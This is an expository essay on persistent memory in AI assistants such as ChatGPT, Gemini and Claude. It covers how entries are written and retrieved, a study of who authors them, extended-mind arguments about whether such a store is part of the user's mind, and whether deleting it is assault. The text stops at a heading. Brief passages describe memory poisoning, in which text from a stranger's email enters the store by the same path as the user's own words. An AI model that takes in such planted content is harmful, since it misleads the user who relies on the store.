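# AI assistants that hold a user's memory and plans: loyalty, manipulation and fiduciary duty

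## How an assistant stores a user's memory and plans

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to ordinary language. The best-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. The model on its own retains nothing between conversations, so users of the early assistants had to explain their circumstances again each time.

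Persistent memory, the information about a user that an assistant keeps after a conversation ends and uses in later ones, removed much of that work. OpenAI added it to ChatGPT in February 2024. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) traces how quickly the company expanded its sales pitch. At launch, OpenAI said memory would save people from repeating information. By April 2025, when ChatGPT began to draw more widely on past chats, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman was writing about systems that get to know a person over a lifetime.

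The *store* is everything an assistant holds about one user. Philosophers ask whether it can be part of a person's mind, lawyers ask what duties the company that keeps it should owe the user, and security researchers ask who else can write to it. The answers depend largely on technical details, such as who wrote an entry and which software controls when the model receives it.

A hypothetical user, Nadia, has talked to one assistant almost daily for fourteen months. Its memory includes her asthma diagnosis, the most she can pay in rent, her plan to leave her employer in March, and something a friend told her in confidence about a divorce. The assistant acquired these four items in different ways and stores them in different forms.

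### What the store contains

The rent limit is the simplest case. Nadia told the assistant to remember that she can't pay more than €1,100 a month, and the system saved the limit as a fact she had asked it to keep. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives similar examples, such as a user who has no car or one who teaches English.

A user mentioned her asthma diagnosis while asking whether a new inhaler could cause a sore throat. The system saved the diagnosis without being asked, so the entry is an *inferred memory*. Some inferred memories, like this one, stay close to what the user said, while others record a trait or a feeling. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026), for example, reproduces a ChatGPT entry about a user's fear of failure in career decisions.

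The friend's divorce has no entry of its own, but it appears in the transcript of a long conversation in which Nadia asked how to help the friend through it. Past chats are still part of the store because the assistant can search them. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a user on a paid plan can ask Claude to find an earlier discussion. The software then looks up the relevant passages and gives them to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

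Besides entries and transcripts, some assistants keep a running profile, a summary of the user that the system rewrites as conversations accumulate. A list of saved facts changes only when someone adds or removes an item, so it becomes outdated. OpenAI gave this as a reason for replacing its older list in June 2026 with what it calls "dreaming". The technology news site Thurrott reported that this means ChatGPT curates memories in the background from the chat history.

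Connected accounts are a borderline case. Google lets eligible subscribers link Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and their search history to Gemini. The mail stays with the mail service, but what the assistant reads there can end up in the assistant's store. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, notes that Gemini's summary of a user includes details from connected apps as well as chats.

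The assistant also stores plans, which, unlike everything above, concern what has not happened yet. A plan can be a goal, which only describes an intention, such as Nadia's intention to leave her job in March. It can be a standing instruction that applies to every later answer, such as her instruction to leave her current employer out of job suggestions. Or it can be a scheduled task, which makes the assistant act on a set date without a new request. Nadia has scheduled the assistant to draft a resignation letter on the first of March.

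A stored plan can also become outdated without anyone changing it. OpenAI gives the example of a note that a user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, which is wrong by Sunday. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that in the company's internal tests, accuracy as time passes rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. Even after this large gain, an assistant could still often mistake an old plan for a current one.

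### Writing, storing, retrieving, using

A remark in one conversation shapes an answer in another by way of four steps. The system writes something down, stores it, retrieves it when a new request comes in, and uses it in composing the reply. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, put the cycle into two equations. Number a user's sessions from 1 upwards, and let M_t stand for the state of the memory after session t, with M_0 empty. Then, in slightly simplified notation:

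M_t = U(M_{t-1}, record_t)

c_t = r(M_{t-1}, x_t)

The second equation applies first. At the start of session t, the user makes a request, x_t. A retrieval procedure, r, searches the memory left by the previous session and returns the context, c_t, that it rates as relevant. The software passes the request and this context to the model together. When the session ends, an update procedure, U, produces the new memory from the old memory and a record of the session. U can extract facts, merge a new entry with an old one, or link entries. The record contains the user's request, the assistant's replies, and anything else the assistant read or did during the session, such as an email it opened.

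Suppose that in session 200 Nadia asks for flats near a part of town she likes. The procedure r searches M_199 and returns the rent limit and the asthma, but not the divorce. The model receives a few lines of text about Nadia followed by her question, and it lists flats under €1,100, with a warning about a damp basement. U then adds that she is looking for a flat in that district, which produces M_200 for the next session.

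Storage differs between systems. The five that Yang and colleagues tested include one that keeps extracted facts, one that keeps linked notes and one that builds a graph of people and things. Consumer products are often simpler. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes memory in many of them as a set of short written statements, all of which the software pastes into the model's instructions before the user's question. In the notation above, c_t is then all of M_{t-1}. Some of the evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from hidden instructions that outsiders extracted from the products. Designs have also moved towards selecting which memories to use. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a response, rather than searching the user's history every time.

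Assistants also differ in when they store memories. Pulipaka and colleagues describe ChatGPT as extracting memories at each turn of a conversation and Claude as doing so at the end of a session. Anthropic has since announced, in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, that Claude now adds to memory during the chat. For a system that stores memories during a chat, t can count turns, and the equations need no change.

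Neither equation changes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. They are the same for Nadia as for any other user of that model, and the same after fourteen months as on the first day. Only the text given to the model differs. The model can use the information about her asthma roughly as a stand-in doctor can use a patient's notes after reading them before the appointment. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if a personal user leaves the relevant setting on, but this contributes to models that serve everyone and does not make the current model specific to Nadia.

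The notation also helps to locate faults. If the assistant recommends a flat at €1,400, U may have recorded the limit wrongly, r may have failed to return it, or the model may have received it but failed to use it. Nadia sees the same bad answer in each case, but the remedy differs. One mistake can also lead to another, because an answer based on a false entry becomes part of the next record, from which U may write a further entry. The record also includes whatever the assistant read, so memory poisoning can use a stranger's email to reach the memory by the same path as Nadia's own words.

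### What the main assistants show their users

The companies' own pages, including Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, describe what each product kept and what users could do about it as of late 2026. Details vary by country and subscription.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| What memory draws on | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files, connected apps such as Gmail | Past chats, the user's instructions, connected Google apps | Topics that Claude saves during chats and cloud tasks; past chats, through search |
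| What the user can see | A memory summary; a list of sources under some replies | A summary by category, with a history of changes | Short files, one per topic; links to the past chats it refers to |
| How the user corrects it | Edits the summary or a saved memory, or tells ChatGPT | Edits the summary, or types a request to add or remove a detail | Edits or deletes a file, or tells Claude |
| Health and similar topics | Can appear in memory if the user shares them | Gemini may use them if they appear in chats | Off by default; the user can turn them on |
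| Moving memory | Exports the chat history | Imports a pasted summary or a file of past chats | Imports and exports memory, as an experimental feature |

Gemini was the last of the three to give users a single page of this kind. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reported its arrival on 10 November 2026. The page has categories for background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Google officially offers it to adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge also opened it from abroad on a free account. To use Gemini's import tool, which dates from March, the user pastes a prompt into the old assistant and then pastes the reply into Gemini. Google does not offer the tool in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

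Such a page can show a user much less than the assistant has stored. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's summary is a high-level view and may omit details. The company added a list of sources under replies in May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), but the list may not show every factor that shaped an answer. Anthropic says that its topic files show everything Claude remembers, but past chats also remain searchable. Nadia could therefore read her whole summary and find nothing about her friend, yet her assistant could still bring up the divorce.

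Editing has similar limits. A ChatGPT user can select an option to stop mentions of something, but this only makes references to it less frequent and doesn't delete the source. After Ellis told Gemini to remove the fact that she had two cats, it could no longer give the number, but it could still report that she had changed something about cats in her summary.

### Who writes the entries

Companies describe memory as something the user directs. Dash and colleagues checked this against the accounts of 80 ChatGPT users, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Most were in Europe, and about a third were in the United States. Each had held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days of active use. The participants used their right under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, to obtain a copy of their data, which they donated to the researchers.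 The researchers found a total of 2,050 memory entries in 65 of the 80 accounts.

The researchers searched the message that triggered each entry for words such as "remember", "save" or "note that". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed an explicit request, and the system created the other 96% on its own. The method probably overstates the gap somewhat, because it would miss requests in unusual wording or in a language the search terms did not cover. But no plausible correction would reverse a ratio of more than twenty to one. The data also come from ChatGPT's list of separate entries, and users do even less of the writing when the system curates memory in the background.

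Personal data, as the GDPR defines it, appeared in 28% of entries, and 7% of entries fell into the law's specially protected categories, mostly health. Of the 65 people with entries, 35% had health information in memory, although OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT would not proactively remember sensitive details. The user's state of mind was the subject of 52% of all entries. Desires were the most common kind, and 97% of the 65 people had at least one on record. About 68% had at least one recorded intention, so it is common for a store to contain plans like Nadia's.

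The language model GPT-4o sorted the entries to produce these shares. Two of the researchers also labelled a sample by hand. GPT-4o agreed with them 93% of the time on states of mind but only 73% of the time on personal data, so the 28% figure for personal data is less reliable.

Dash and colleagues found that 84% of ChatGPT's memory entries were directly grounded in what the user had told it. This only partly supports Gaertner's argument that a memory log contains less of what people said than of what a system decided they meant. On this evidence, the system influences the log mainly by choosing what to keep. From nearly 23,000 exchanges in the conversations concerned, it saved about 2,000 remarks, usually without being asked.

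### Who controls each step

The *user* is the person whose information the assistant keeps. The *provider* is the company that develops or runs the assistant, and in Nadia's case one company does both. A *third party* is anyone else, such as an advertiser, an employer, a friend, a court or an attacker.

At the writing stage, Nadia decides what to say, and she can request an entry, correct one, or open a temporary chat that adds nothing to memory. The provider designs U, including the rules for what is worth keeping, and can exclude whole subjects. For example, Claude will not save criminal history, immigration status, financial account numbers or government identity numbers, even when the user asks. Third parties mostly supply information for the assistant to process, as when someone sends an email that the assistant reads.

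The provider largely controls storage, since the record sits on its systems under its retention rules. Google has human reviewers read a portion of Gemini chats, which it first disconnects from the user's account, and it processes Gemini data where a government's legal request requires it. An employer can also have considerable control. On Claude's plans for organisations, an owner who turns memory off deletes every member's entries at once. Anthropic says that owners cannot view or edit an individual's memories, but that administrators can export them along with the conversation history. Nadia uses a personal account. If she had planned her resignation on one that her employer paid for, its ability to export her memories would matter more to her than the restriction on viewing them.

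Users control retrieval mainly through switches. Nadia can turn memory off or exclude it from a particular chat, but the provider's procedure r chooses which entries bear on a question. Even after a user turns memory off, OpenAI keeps some limited uses of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

Nadia can judge an answer based on her stored information before she acts on it, but she has less chance to do so when the assistant uses that information to act for her, such as by filling in a form or writing to a landlord. For such tasks, Gemini passes on whatever the other service needs. Google says this can include a name, an address or information the user finds sensitive. The recipient then handles it under its own policy. Google does not currently use Gemini chats to show ads, and it promises to tell users clearly if it decides to change that.

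Nadia's friend told her a story, and Nadia typed it into a chat. The settings that govern what happens to it at each of the four steps belong to Nadia's account, so the friend cannot change them.

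## When an outside store counts as part of someone's mind

Nadia's settings give her a customer's control over the store, but her relation to it may be much closer. According to the *extended mind* thesis, which some philosophers accept, things outside the body can literally be part of a person's mind under certain conditions. If the thesis is true and the store meets those conditions, the rent limit on the provider's server is one of Nadia's beliefs, just as much as anything she knows by heart.

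The thesis that an outside store can be part of someone's mind comes from *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Their main example was a paper notebook, which only holds what its owner wrote. An assistant's store differs from the notebook in ways that affect almost every step of the argument.

### The argument from Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin with the video game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. A player can check whether a shape will fit by rotating it mentally, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or by pressing a button that rotates it on the screen, which takes about 300. They then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant's work seems to be part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat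 it differently just because the rotation happens outside the skull.

In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the thesis, Clark calls the underlying rule the *parity principle*. It holds that a part of the world is part of a cognitive process while it does something that people would readily accept as part of such a process if it happened in the head. The test is what that part of the world does, regardless of where it is or whether it resembles a brain.

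The notebook example is meant for someone who accepts this about rotating shapes but still insists that beliefs are in the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed that it was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Philosophers call a belief *standing* when a person holds it without having it in mind, and *occurrent* when it is currently in mind. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, because the entry was ready to guide him just as Inga's memory was ready to guide her.

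Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, breaks the argument into steps. In slightly simplified form they are:

1. The entries in Otto's notebook play the same part in explaining his behaviour and thoughts as the standing beliefs in his brain.
2. The standing beliefs in Otto's brain are mental states of his.
3. Anything that plays the same part as one of a person's mental states is itself one of that person's mental states.
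4. So the entries in the notebook are mental states of Otto's.
5. Anything that contains some of a person's mental states is part of that person's mind.
6. So the notebook is part of Otto's mind, and his mind extends into the world.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but one might doubt that the notebook does the same job as a memory. Perhaps Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about where the museum is when he looks. Clark replies that one could equally say that Inga believes only that the address is in her memory until she retrieves it. Nobody describes her that way, because she uses her memory without holding any beliefs about it, and Otto uses his notebook just as automatically.

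Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but some time ago wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, so he walks to 51st Street. The two men behave differently because they believe different things, and before they look in their notebooks, the only relevant difference between them is what is written there.

"The Extended Mind" allows that conscious experience may depend entirely on the brain. It makes its claim about standing beliefs, which people hold without being conscious of them most of the time.

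### Four conditions, and who does the looking up

Not everything a person can look up is something the person believes. Clark and Chalmers name four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- **Constant use:** Otto rarely acts on a matter the notebook covers without consulting it.
- **Direct availability:** he can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement:** he accepts what he finds there without checking it.
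- **Past endorsement:** he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers doubted whether past endorsement was necessary, since people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Clark later dropped it and kept the other three criteria. Dropping it hardly matters for Otto, who wrote every line himself, but it matters a great deal for an assistant's store, because the system may write most of the entries unasked, as ChatGPT does.

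Otto also reads his notebook himself, whereas software searches Nadia's store for her. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) met a related difficulty in *ChatGPT, extended*, when they connected a language model to a searchable database of Clark's publications and asked whether the database extended the model. A separate program ran each search, so the model, unlike Otto, never decided to look anything up. Smart, the lead author, took this as a reason to doubt that the model was extended, though the three disagreed about how much it mattered. They also imagined a helper called George who fetches information from the notebook for Otto, much as Nadia's assistant fetches it from her store. If George acts at Otto's request, or anticipates what he needs, Otto could perhaps still count as believing what is written in the notebook.

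Nadia, unlike Otto, has a healthy memory. Smart and colleagues argue that also having the information in one's head makes no difference in itself. If Inga relied on a notebook as Otto does, it would have the same claim as his to count as part of its owner's mind. It would have no such claim if she looked things up but then went by her own memory anyway. In a fair test, therefore, Nadia must rely on the store. Suppose she has stopped keeping the €1,100 in mind and asks the assistant whenever she considers a flat.

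### Three entries in Nadia's store

The conditions give different results for the rent limit she dictated, a personality trait the system inferred and she has never seen, and a summary of her plans that the system rewrites overnight.

| | Dictated rent limit | Unseen trait | Rewritten summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Yes, if she asks whenever rent matters | By the assistant, not by Nadia | Yes, if she goes by it in planning her days |
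| Direct availability | Yes, while the service works and the search returns it | No | Yes, for the current wording |
| Automatic endorsement | Yes, if she acts on the figure without checking | She never gets the chance to accept or reject it | Yes, if she trusts each new version |
| Past endorsement | Yes | No | Only for what survives from a version she accepted |

The rent limit closely resembles the address in Otto's notebook, and an occasional failure to retrieve it would not disqualify it as part of the user's mind. Clark and Chalmers point out that Otto cannot read his notebook in the dark, and that Inga does not lose her beliefs when she falls asleep. But they accept that it would be a problem if the information were often missing when it was useful, so an unreliable search procedure would weaken the case.

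Whether belief requires past endorsement matters when an entry is wrong. Suppose the system recorded the limit as €1,400, and Nadia, who no longer remembers the figure, trusts it. If past endorsement isn't required, the reasoning about Twin Otto applies and she now believes that she can pay €1,400. If it is required, she doesn't believe this, because she never accepted that number. Her case differs from Twin Otto's in that he made the mistake himself. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had inserted, but declined to give a categorical answer.

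Suppose that months of chats about work have led the system to record a trait, that Nadia avoids conflict. When she asks how to tell her manager that she is leaving, the model receives this entry and suggests an email instead of a meeting. Like Twin Otto, she might have acted differently if the entry had been different. But Twin Otto accepts what his entry states, that the museum is on 51st Street, and acts on it, whereas Nadia acts on advice that the entry helped to shape and might call the entry false if she saw it. Even if the entry is accurate, it resembles a colleague's private opinion of her more than a belief she holds.

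The rewritten summary is a harder case. The philosopher Terry Dartnall objects that human memory is active while text in a notebook is static. Clark agrees that a notebook's contents do not merge and reorganise in storage as memories do, but denies that this matters, because both guide behaviour in the same way once someone retrieves them. A summary that changes overnight is more like human memory than Otto's notebook is, so the rewriting in itself can't disqualify it.

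The difficulty is that the provider controls the procedure. Suppose Nadia read and accepted a summary on Monday stating that she would leave her employer in March. On Tuesday it states that she is considering a move in the spring. Gertler discusses a similar change, in which someone swaps Otto's notebook for about an hour with a copy that gives a different address. She judges an hour too short for the copy's contents to become his beliefs under the original conditions. By that standard, Nadia would need to use Tuesday's wording for some time before it counted as her belief, and a line that changed every few nights might never count.

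### A notebook or another person

An assistant can answer its user, unlike a notebook, but this alone does not prevent it from counting as part of the user's mind. Clark and Chalmers see no reason in principle why one person's mental states should not consist partly of another person's. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. The waiter at someone's favourite restaurant might hold that person's beliefs about their favourite meals. Such cases require a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. Clark later judged that other people would only rarely qualify, because listeners normally scrutinise what others tell them. He also excluded Google on a mobile device, because users do not automatically endorse what it tells them.

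Even if a secretary can hold some of an employer's beliefs, the secretary's own opinion of the employer is not one of them. Similarly, Nadia's assistant works like a notebook when it repeats what she dictated, but more like another person when it interprets and selects. A single reply can do both. Suppose it tells her that her limit is €1,100 and that, since she dislikes conflict, she should email the landlord to ask for a reduction. The limit comes from her own note, but the remark about conflict is an interpretation she never made and didn't choose to bring up.

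Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that generative AI fits neither theories of the extended mind nor accounts of social interaction. Theories of the extended mind began with passive objects, so they treat the human as the only source of new material, whereas generative AI produces material of its own and adapts it to the user. They do not regard these systems as social partners because they hold that the systems lack autonomy and understanding and have only purposes that derive from people.

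They call the case in between *midtended cognition*. It occurs when a generative system's contributions become part of a person's intentional production of something, such as a text, and the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result. In their everyday example, a speaker can't find the right word for the style of the philosopher Gilles Deleuze. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker adopts it as the word they were looking for. An AI system could supply the word in the same way.

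Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe such processes along two dimensions. *Width* is how much of the context and the person's history the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written and read. *Depth* is how finely the contributions of person and system interlock, from whole texts, through sentences and single words, to signals in the brain. They class exchanging whole messages with a chatbot as conversation because it is too shallow to count as midtended.

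Persistent memory therefore increases width (how much context the assistant draws on) without increasing depth (how closely its contributions are interwoven with the user's own). When Nadia's assistant gives her a complete resignation letter, the exchange is still a conversation, however much the assistant has stored about her. If it instead suggested the next few words as she typed, and she accepted them as what she had meant, the letter would be midtended.

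The sense of authorship in this definition is weak evidence that a thought is the person's own. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo accept that people may adopt a suggestion because they are lazy or fear that their own standards are lower than the machine's. They also warn that a system could adapt to both a user's whole history and its developer's goals without the user being able to tell. In either case, Nadia might feel that her letter was entirely her own.

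Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) is more welcoming. It says that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems, which fluidly incorporate non-biological resources, and that people should therefore think differently about both the threats and the promises of AI. This is compatible with every result in the table above, because people may naturally build such systems even if most of the entries in their assistants fail the conditions.

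### Objections and replies

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa describe the *coupling-constitution fallacy*, the mistake of concluding that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. They open with a joke about it: "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" The answer they attribute to Clark is that it was coupled to the mathematician. Nerve cells make a muscle contract, but they aren't part of the muscle. Similarly, Otto's constant and trusting use of his notebook shows that it affects his thinking, but leaves open whether it is part of his thinking.

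To decide whether an outside store is part of someone's mind, Adams and Aizawa want a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes a process cognitive. Their own proposal requires certain kinds of causal process and *non-derived content*. The word "dog" has derived content because its meaning depends on a convention among English speakers, whereas a brain state that represents a dog needs no such convention. The writing in a notebook and the text of an assistant's memory entry have only derived content. Adams and Aizawa also point to regularities that psychologists find in human memory and would not expect in notebooks, such as people's tendency to recall the most recent items on a list especially well. They deny that any human mind extends into outside objects, though they accept that this is logically possible, as Piredda (2017) notes in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution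 Fallacy*.

Clark replies that neither a notebook nor a single neuron is cognitive on its own, and that what matters is the role each plays in a larger system. He also argues that derived content can occur inside the head. Someone who solves a problem by imagining two overlapping circles, as in a Venn diagram, relies on a convention about what the overlap means. Adams and Aizawa answer that convention fixes the meaning of circles on paper, but this doesn't show that the mental image gets its meaning in the same way. Clark's other example is harder for them to answer. He imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words, which the Martians read back later. Most people would call this memory, although the stored content is as conventional as Otto's handwriting. In a further reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark attributes much of the dispute to misunderstandings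 but finds a couple of real disagreements.

The argument about Otto relies on the premise that whatever functions as a belief is a belief. Without that premise, the charge of fallacy would be fair, because "Otto always carries it" does not by itself show that "it is part of his mind". Adams and Aizawa reject the premise because they think the nature of the process matters as well as its role. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes something cognitive, so neither side can yet prove its case. Their warning applies fully to the entry about Nadia's dislike of conflict, which influences what she does without functioning as one of her beliefs.

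Another common objection is that the mind would expand without limit. If a notebook counts, a library or the whole internet might too. The conditions are partly meant to prevent this, and Clark uses them to exclude a book on a shelf at home. In *Extended cognition and constitution*, Kirchhoff argues that arguments of this type either threaten to let in too much, a result known as cognitive bloat, or reach an impasse over how finely to describe the role an outside thing must play. Clark prefers a coarse description, which requires that people typically trust the information and that it guide their reasoning and behaviour in roughly the usual ways. He says he does not know how to argue further with anyone whose intuitions differ, and he concedes that many people would find the resulting mind bloated.

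Assistants make the objection more pressing. If a user consults one about everything and believes every answer, then by Clark's three remaining conditions the user already believes, before asking, whatever the assistant would reply about Norwegian tax law. That is very hard to accept, and it suggests that dropping the condition of past endorsement was a mistake, at least for systems that compose new answers. Restoring the condition has a drawback, since it would exclude beliefs that people pick up without noticing. But it would keep the dictated rent limit and exclude both the unseen trait and the tax law, which seems right.

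Gertler accepts that Otto's notebook is on a par with the standing beliefs in his brain, but she argues that neither belongs to the mind in the sense that defines the self. The notebook affects what Otto does only by giving him an occurrent belief about the address, meaning one he is thinking at that moment. If his occurrent states stayed the same, he would walk the same way whatever the notebook contained. The same is true of Inga's memory, so Gertler concludes that only occurrent thoughts and experiences are strictly mental.

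In one of Gertler's cases, Elsa wants to be rid of some unpleasant beliefs, so she lets a demon, which she mistakes for a virtuous being, decide what she believes. Gertler argues that the demon then meets all four conditions for being part of Elsa's mind, though Elsa would surely regard it as an outside force. A user who turns on memory and lets the system choose what to record has given a similar but much smaller general permission. However, the original condition requires that the person accepted *the information*, and Elsa accepted only its source. Read strictly, it excludes both the demon's beliefs and entries that a user merely allowed the system to write.

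In her other case, Otto shares the notebook with his twin, Ingo, who trusts its entries just as much. The brothers would then share the same beliefs, and Otto would have no special access to his own. Clark answers a similar worry by saying that exclusive access may be just an accident of how human memory works. If scientists found a way to tap into his memories, they would still be his. By this reasoning, Nadia's store could still be part of her mind even if a provider's staff could read it.

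Gertler's alternative places Nadia's knowledge of her own address outside her mind whenever she is thinking of something else, which is a serious drawback. Clark and Chalmers object that this would reduce the self to a bundle of momentary states and threaten its continuity. Gertler compares a person's thoughts to cars from one factory, which belong together because of their common origin, although the factory is not a car. The comparison explains how the thoughts could form a group, but does less to explain why the memories that produce them should matter so little to who someone is.

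Keith Butler, another critic whom Clark answers, argues that the real mind is wherever final control over action lies, which is always in the brain. Clark applies the same test inside the head. If the frontal lobes had final control, nothing else in the brain would count as part of the mind. That would exclude all stored knowledge, which, like an outside store, makes no decisions.

### The weaker claim that tools scaffold thought

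Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, accepts that tools greatly enhance human thought but denies that brain and tool merge into a single mind. As Clark reports his argument, the parts of a body evolved to cooperate, so signals between them need little checking. Notebooks and diaries lie in a shared space where other people can deceive and sabotage, so their users need defences. A store that the provider maintains, and that may take in text from a stranger's email, is more exposed to deception and sabotage than Otto's notebook.

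Clark answers that a store's status depends on how far people actually guard against deception. If someone tampered with Otto's notebook, it would stop being part of his mind only once he grew cautious. Oddly, this means that tampering doesn't change the status of Nadia's store as long as she suspects nothing. But if she reads a news report about attacks on assistants and starts to check every answer, the store stops being part of her mind, even though nobody has touched an entry. Clark's standard is the normal level of risk in a person's surroundings, which users of such a new technology have had little time to learn.

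The more modest view is that such tools are *scaffolding*, external structure that changes the mental demands of a task, whether or not it is part of the mind. Nadia's store is clearly scaffolding, because it lets her compare flats without keeping every requirement in mind. Scaffolding can be more or less reliable, and more or less closely fitted to one person. An extended mind would be an extreme case, in which someone relied on a closely fitted tool as unthinkingly as on their own memory. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo point out that earlier theories assumed people did the fitting themselves, whereas with generative AI the system, or rather the company behind it, does the fitting.

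Most of what today's assistants store is closer to scaffolding for the user's mind than to an extension of it. The exceptions are entries like the dictated rent limit, and perhaps facts the system saved from Nadia's own words, like her asthma diagnosis, if she comes to rely on them as Otto relies on his notebook. Most users probably don't, since they still remember their own diagnoses.

The strong thesis matters most for judging what someone does to Nadia by deleting or altering her store. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's environment may in some cases have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. That suggestion loses its main support if the store is only a tool, even a very valuable one.

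Questions about loyalty and fiduciary duty don't depend on the extended mind thesis, because they concern the power that one party holds over another. A lawyer owes a client duties concerning the file the lawyer keeps, though no one thinks that file is part of the client's mind. If the whole assistant were part of Nadia's mind, it would even be hard to ask whether it is loyal to her, since loyalty requires two parties. We can also describe manipulation and memory poisoning by treating the assistant only as scaffolding for her thinking, as implied by the term *hostile scaffolding*, which means structure that works against its user. The thesis doesn't settle whether an old plan should bind Nadia, because even an intention held only in her head gives way when she changes her mind.

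## Deleting, altering or selling the store

If a store can be part of its user's mind, a provider that wipes or changes it may have done something closer to an offence against the person, like breaking the user's arm, than to property damage, like breaking their laptop.

### The argument for extended assault

Carter and Palermos (2016), in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, put the argument in two premises and a conclusion. Slightly simplified, they are:

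1. Intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for the person's mental and other faculties is personal assault.
2. External devices can partly make up a person's mental faculties, if the person has properly integrated them into their thinking.
3. So intentionally compromising a device that someone has integrated in this way plausibly counts as personal assault.

The first premise follows a precedent in UK law, under which bodily injury includes injury to the parts of the body "responsible for his mental and other faculties". Carter and Palermos think this wording, which defines the parts by what they do, leaves open whether every such part must be biological. The second premise is a version of the extended mind thesis, which Carter and Palermos do not try to prove. They conclude only that the idea of extended assault deserves serious consideration.

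Unlike the conditions that Otto's notebook meets, their test of integration requires person and device to affect each other continuously and in both directions. A phone number saved on a SIM card and a shopping list both fail, because the person only reads them. By this test Nadia's dictated rent limit isn't part of her mind either, although it is the entry most like the address in Otto's notebook. The store as a whole is a stronger candidate, because her questions change its contents, and its contents affect the answers she gets and so what she asks next.

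Carter and Palermos imagine a hacker whose malware ruins two laptops. One is new, and the owner of the other has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts, notifications and default programs to suit their habits. On their view, only the owner of the older laptop has suffered an assault, because that laptop had become part of how its owner thinks. After fourteen months of almost daily use, Nadia is in a similar position to that owner.

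Carter and Palermos argue that destroying a device can be an assault even if the device can be replaced, as it would be with a bionic leg. They concede that damage to the hardware matters less if a new laptop can run exactly like the old one within hours, but the online account and the copy in the cloud then need the protection. This fits Nadia's case, because her store exists only on the provider's servers. In *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds*, Chatterjee similarly compares unlawful interference with such objects to battery or false imprisonment.

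### Ruiz Rivera's reply

Ruiz Rivera (2026), in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, first objects that the test of integration would count too much as part of the mind, a problem known as cognitive bloat, and that it conflicts with the common assumption that some thinking happens wholly inside the brain. The worry about bloat seems reasonable, because a driver and a steering wheel affect each other continuously, and so do two people having an argument.

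These objections do not refute other versions of the extended mind thesis, so Ruiz Rivera also poses a dilemma about the ethics of extended assault. If harm to an integrated device counts as "assault" only because the boundary of the person has been redrawn, the harm has a new name but is no worse than before. If the new name is meant to bring stronger protection, Ruiz Rivera thinks this is a mistake, because the ethical right against assault does not protect people more strongly than the right against property damage.

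Everyday comparisons give this some support. Burning the only copy of someone's novel is much worse than shoving a stranger, even though it is damage to property and not an assault. The two laptops don't count against Ruiz Rivera either, because the owner of the older one has lost two years of adjustments, which makes the damage more serious even if the laptop was only a possession.

Carter and Palermos have a stronger example in Neil Harbisson, an artist born without colour vision who hears colours through a device fixed into his skull. In 2012 police officers tried to pull it off his head because they thought he was filming them. Carter and Palermos argue that if the officers had scrambled the colours he hears but left his body unhurt, only a prejudice in favour of biology could lead someone to see this as mere property damage. They may be right about Harbisson, but his device is attached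 to bone, which probably explains much of the reaction to his case, and a text file on a company's server is not attached to the user's body.

The dilemma is less convincing for online stores in one respect. It compares assault with damage to the victim's property, and Nadia doesn't own the provider's disks. If the provider wipes them, it may damage nothing she owns, so she would have to rely on her contract and data protection law. Treating the act as assault would fill this gap, but so would a clear legal duty to look after stored data, which courts could apply without deciding whether the store is part of her mind.

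### Mental privacy

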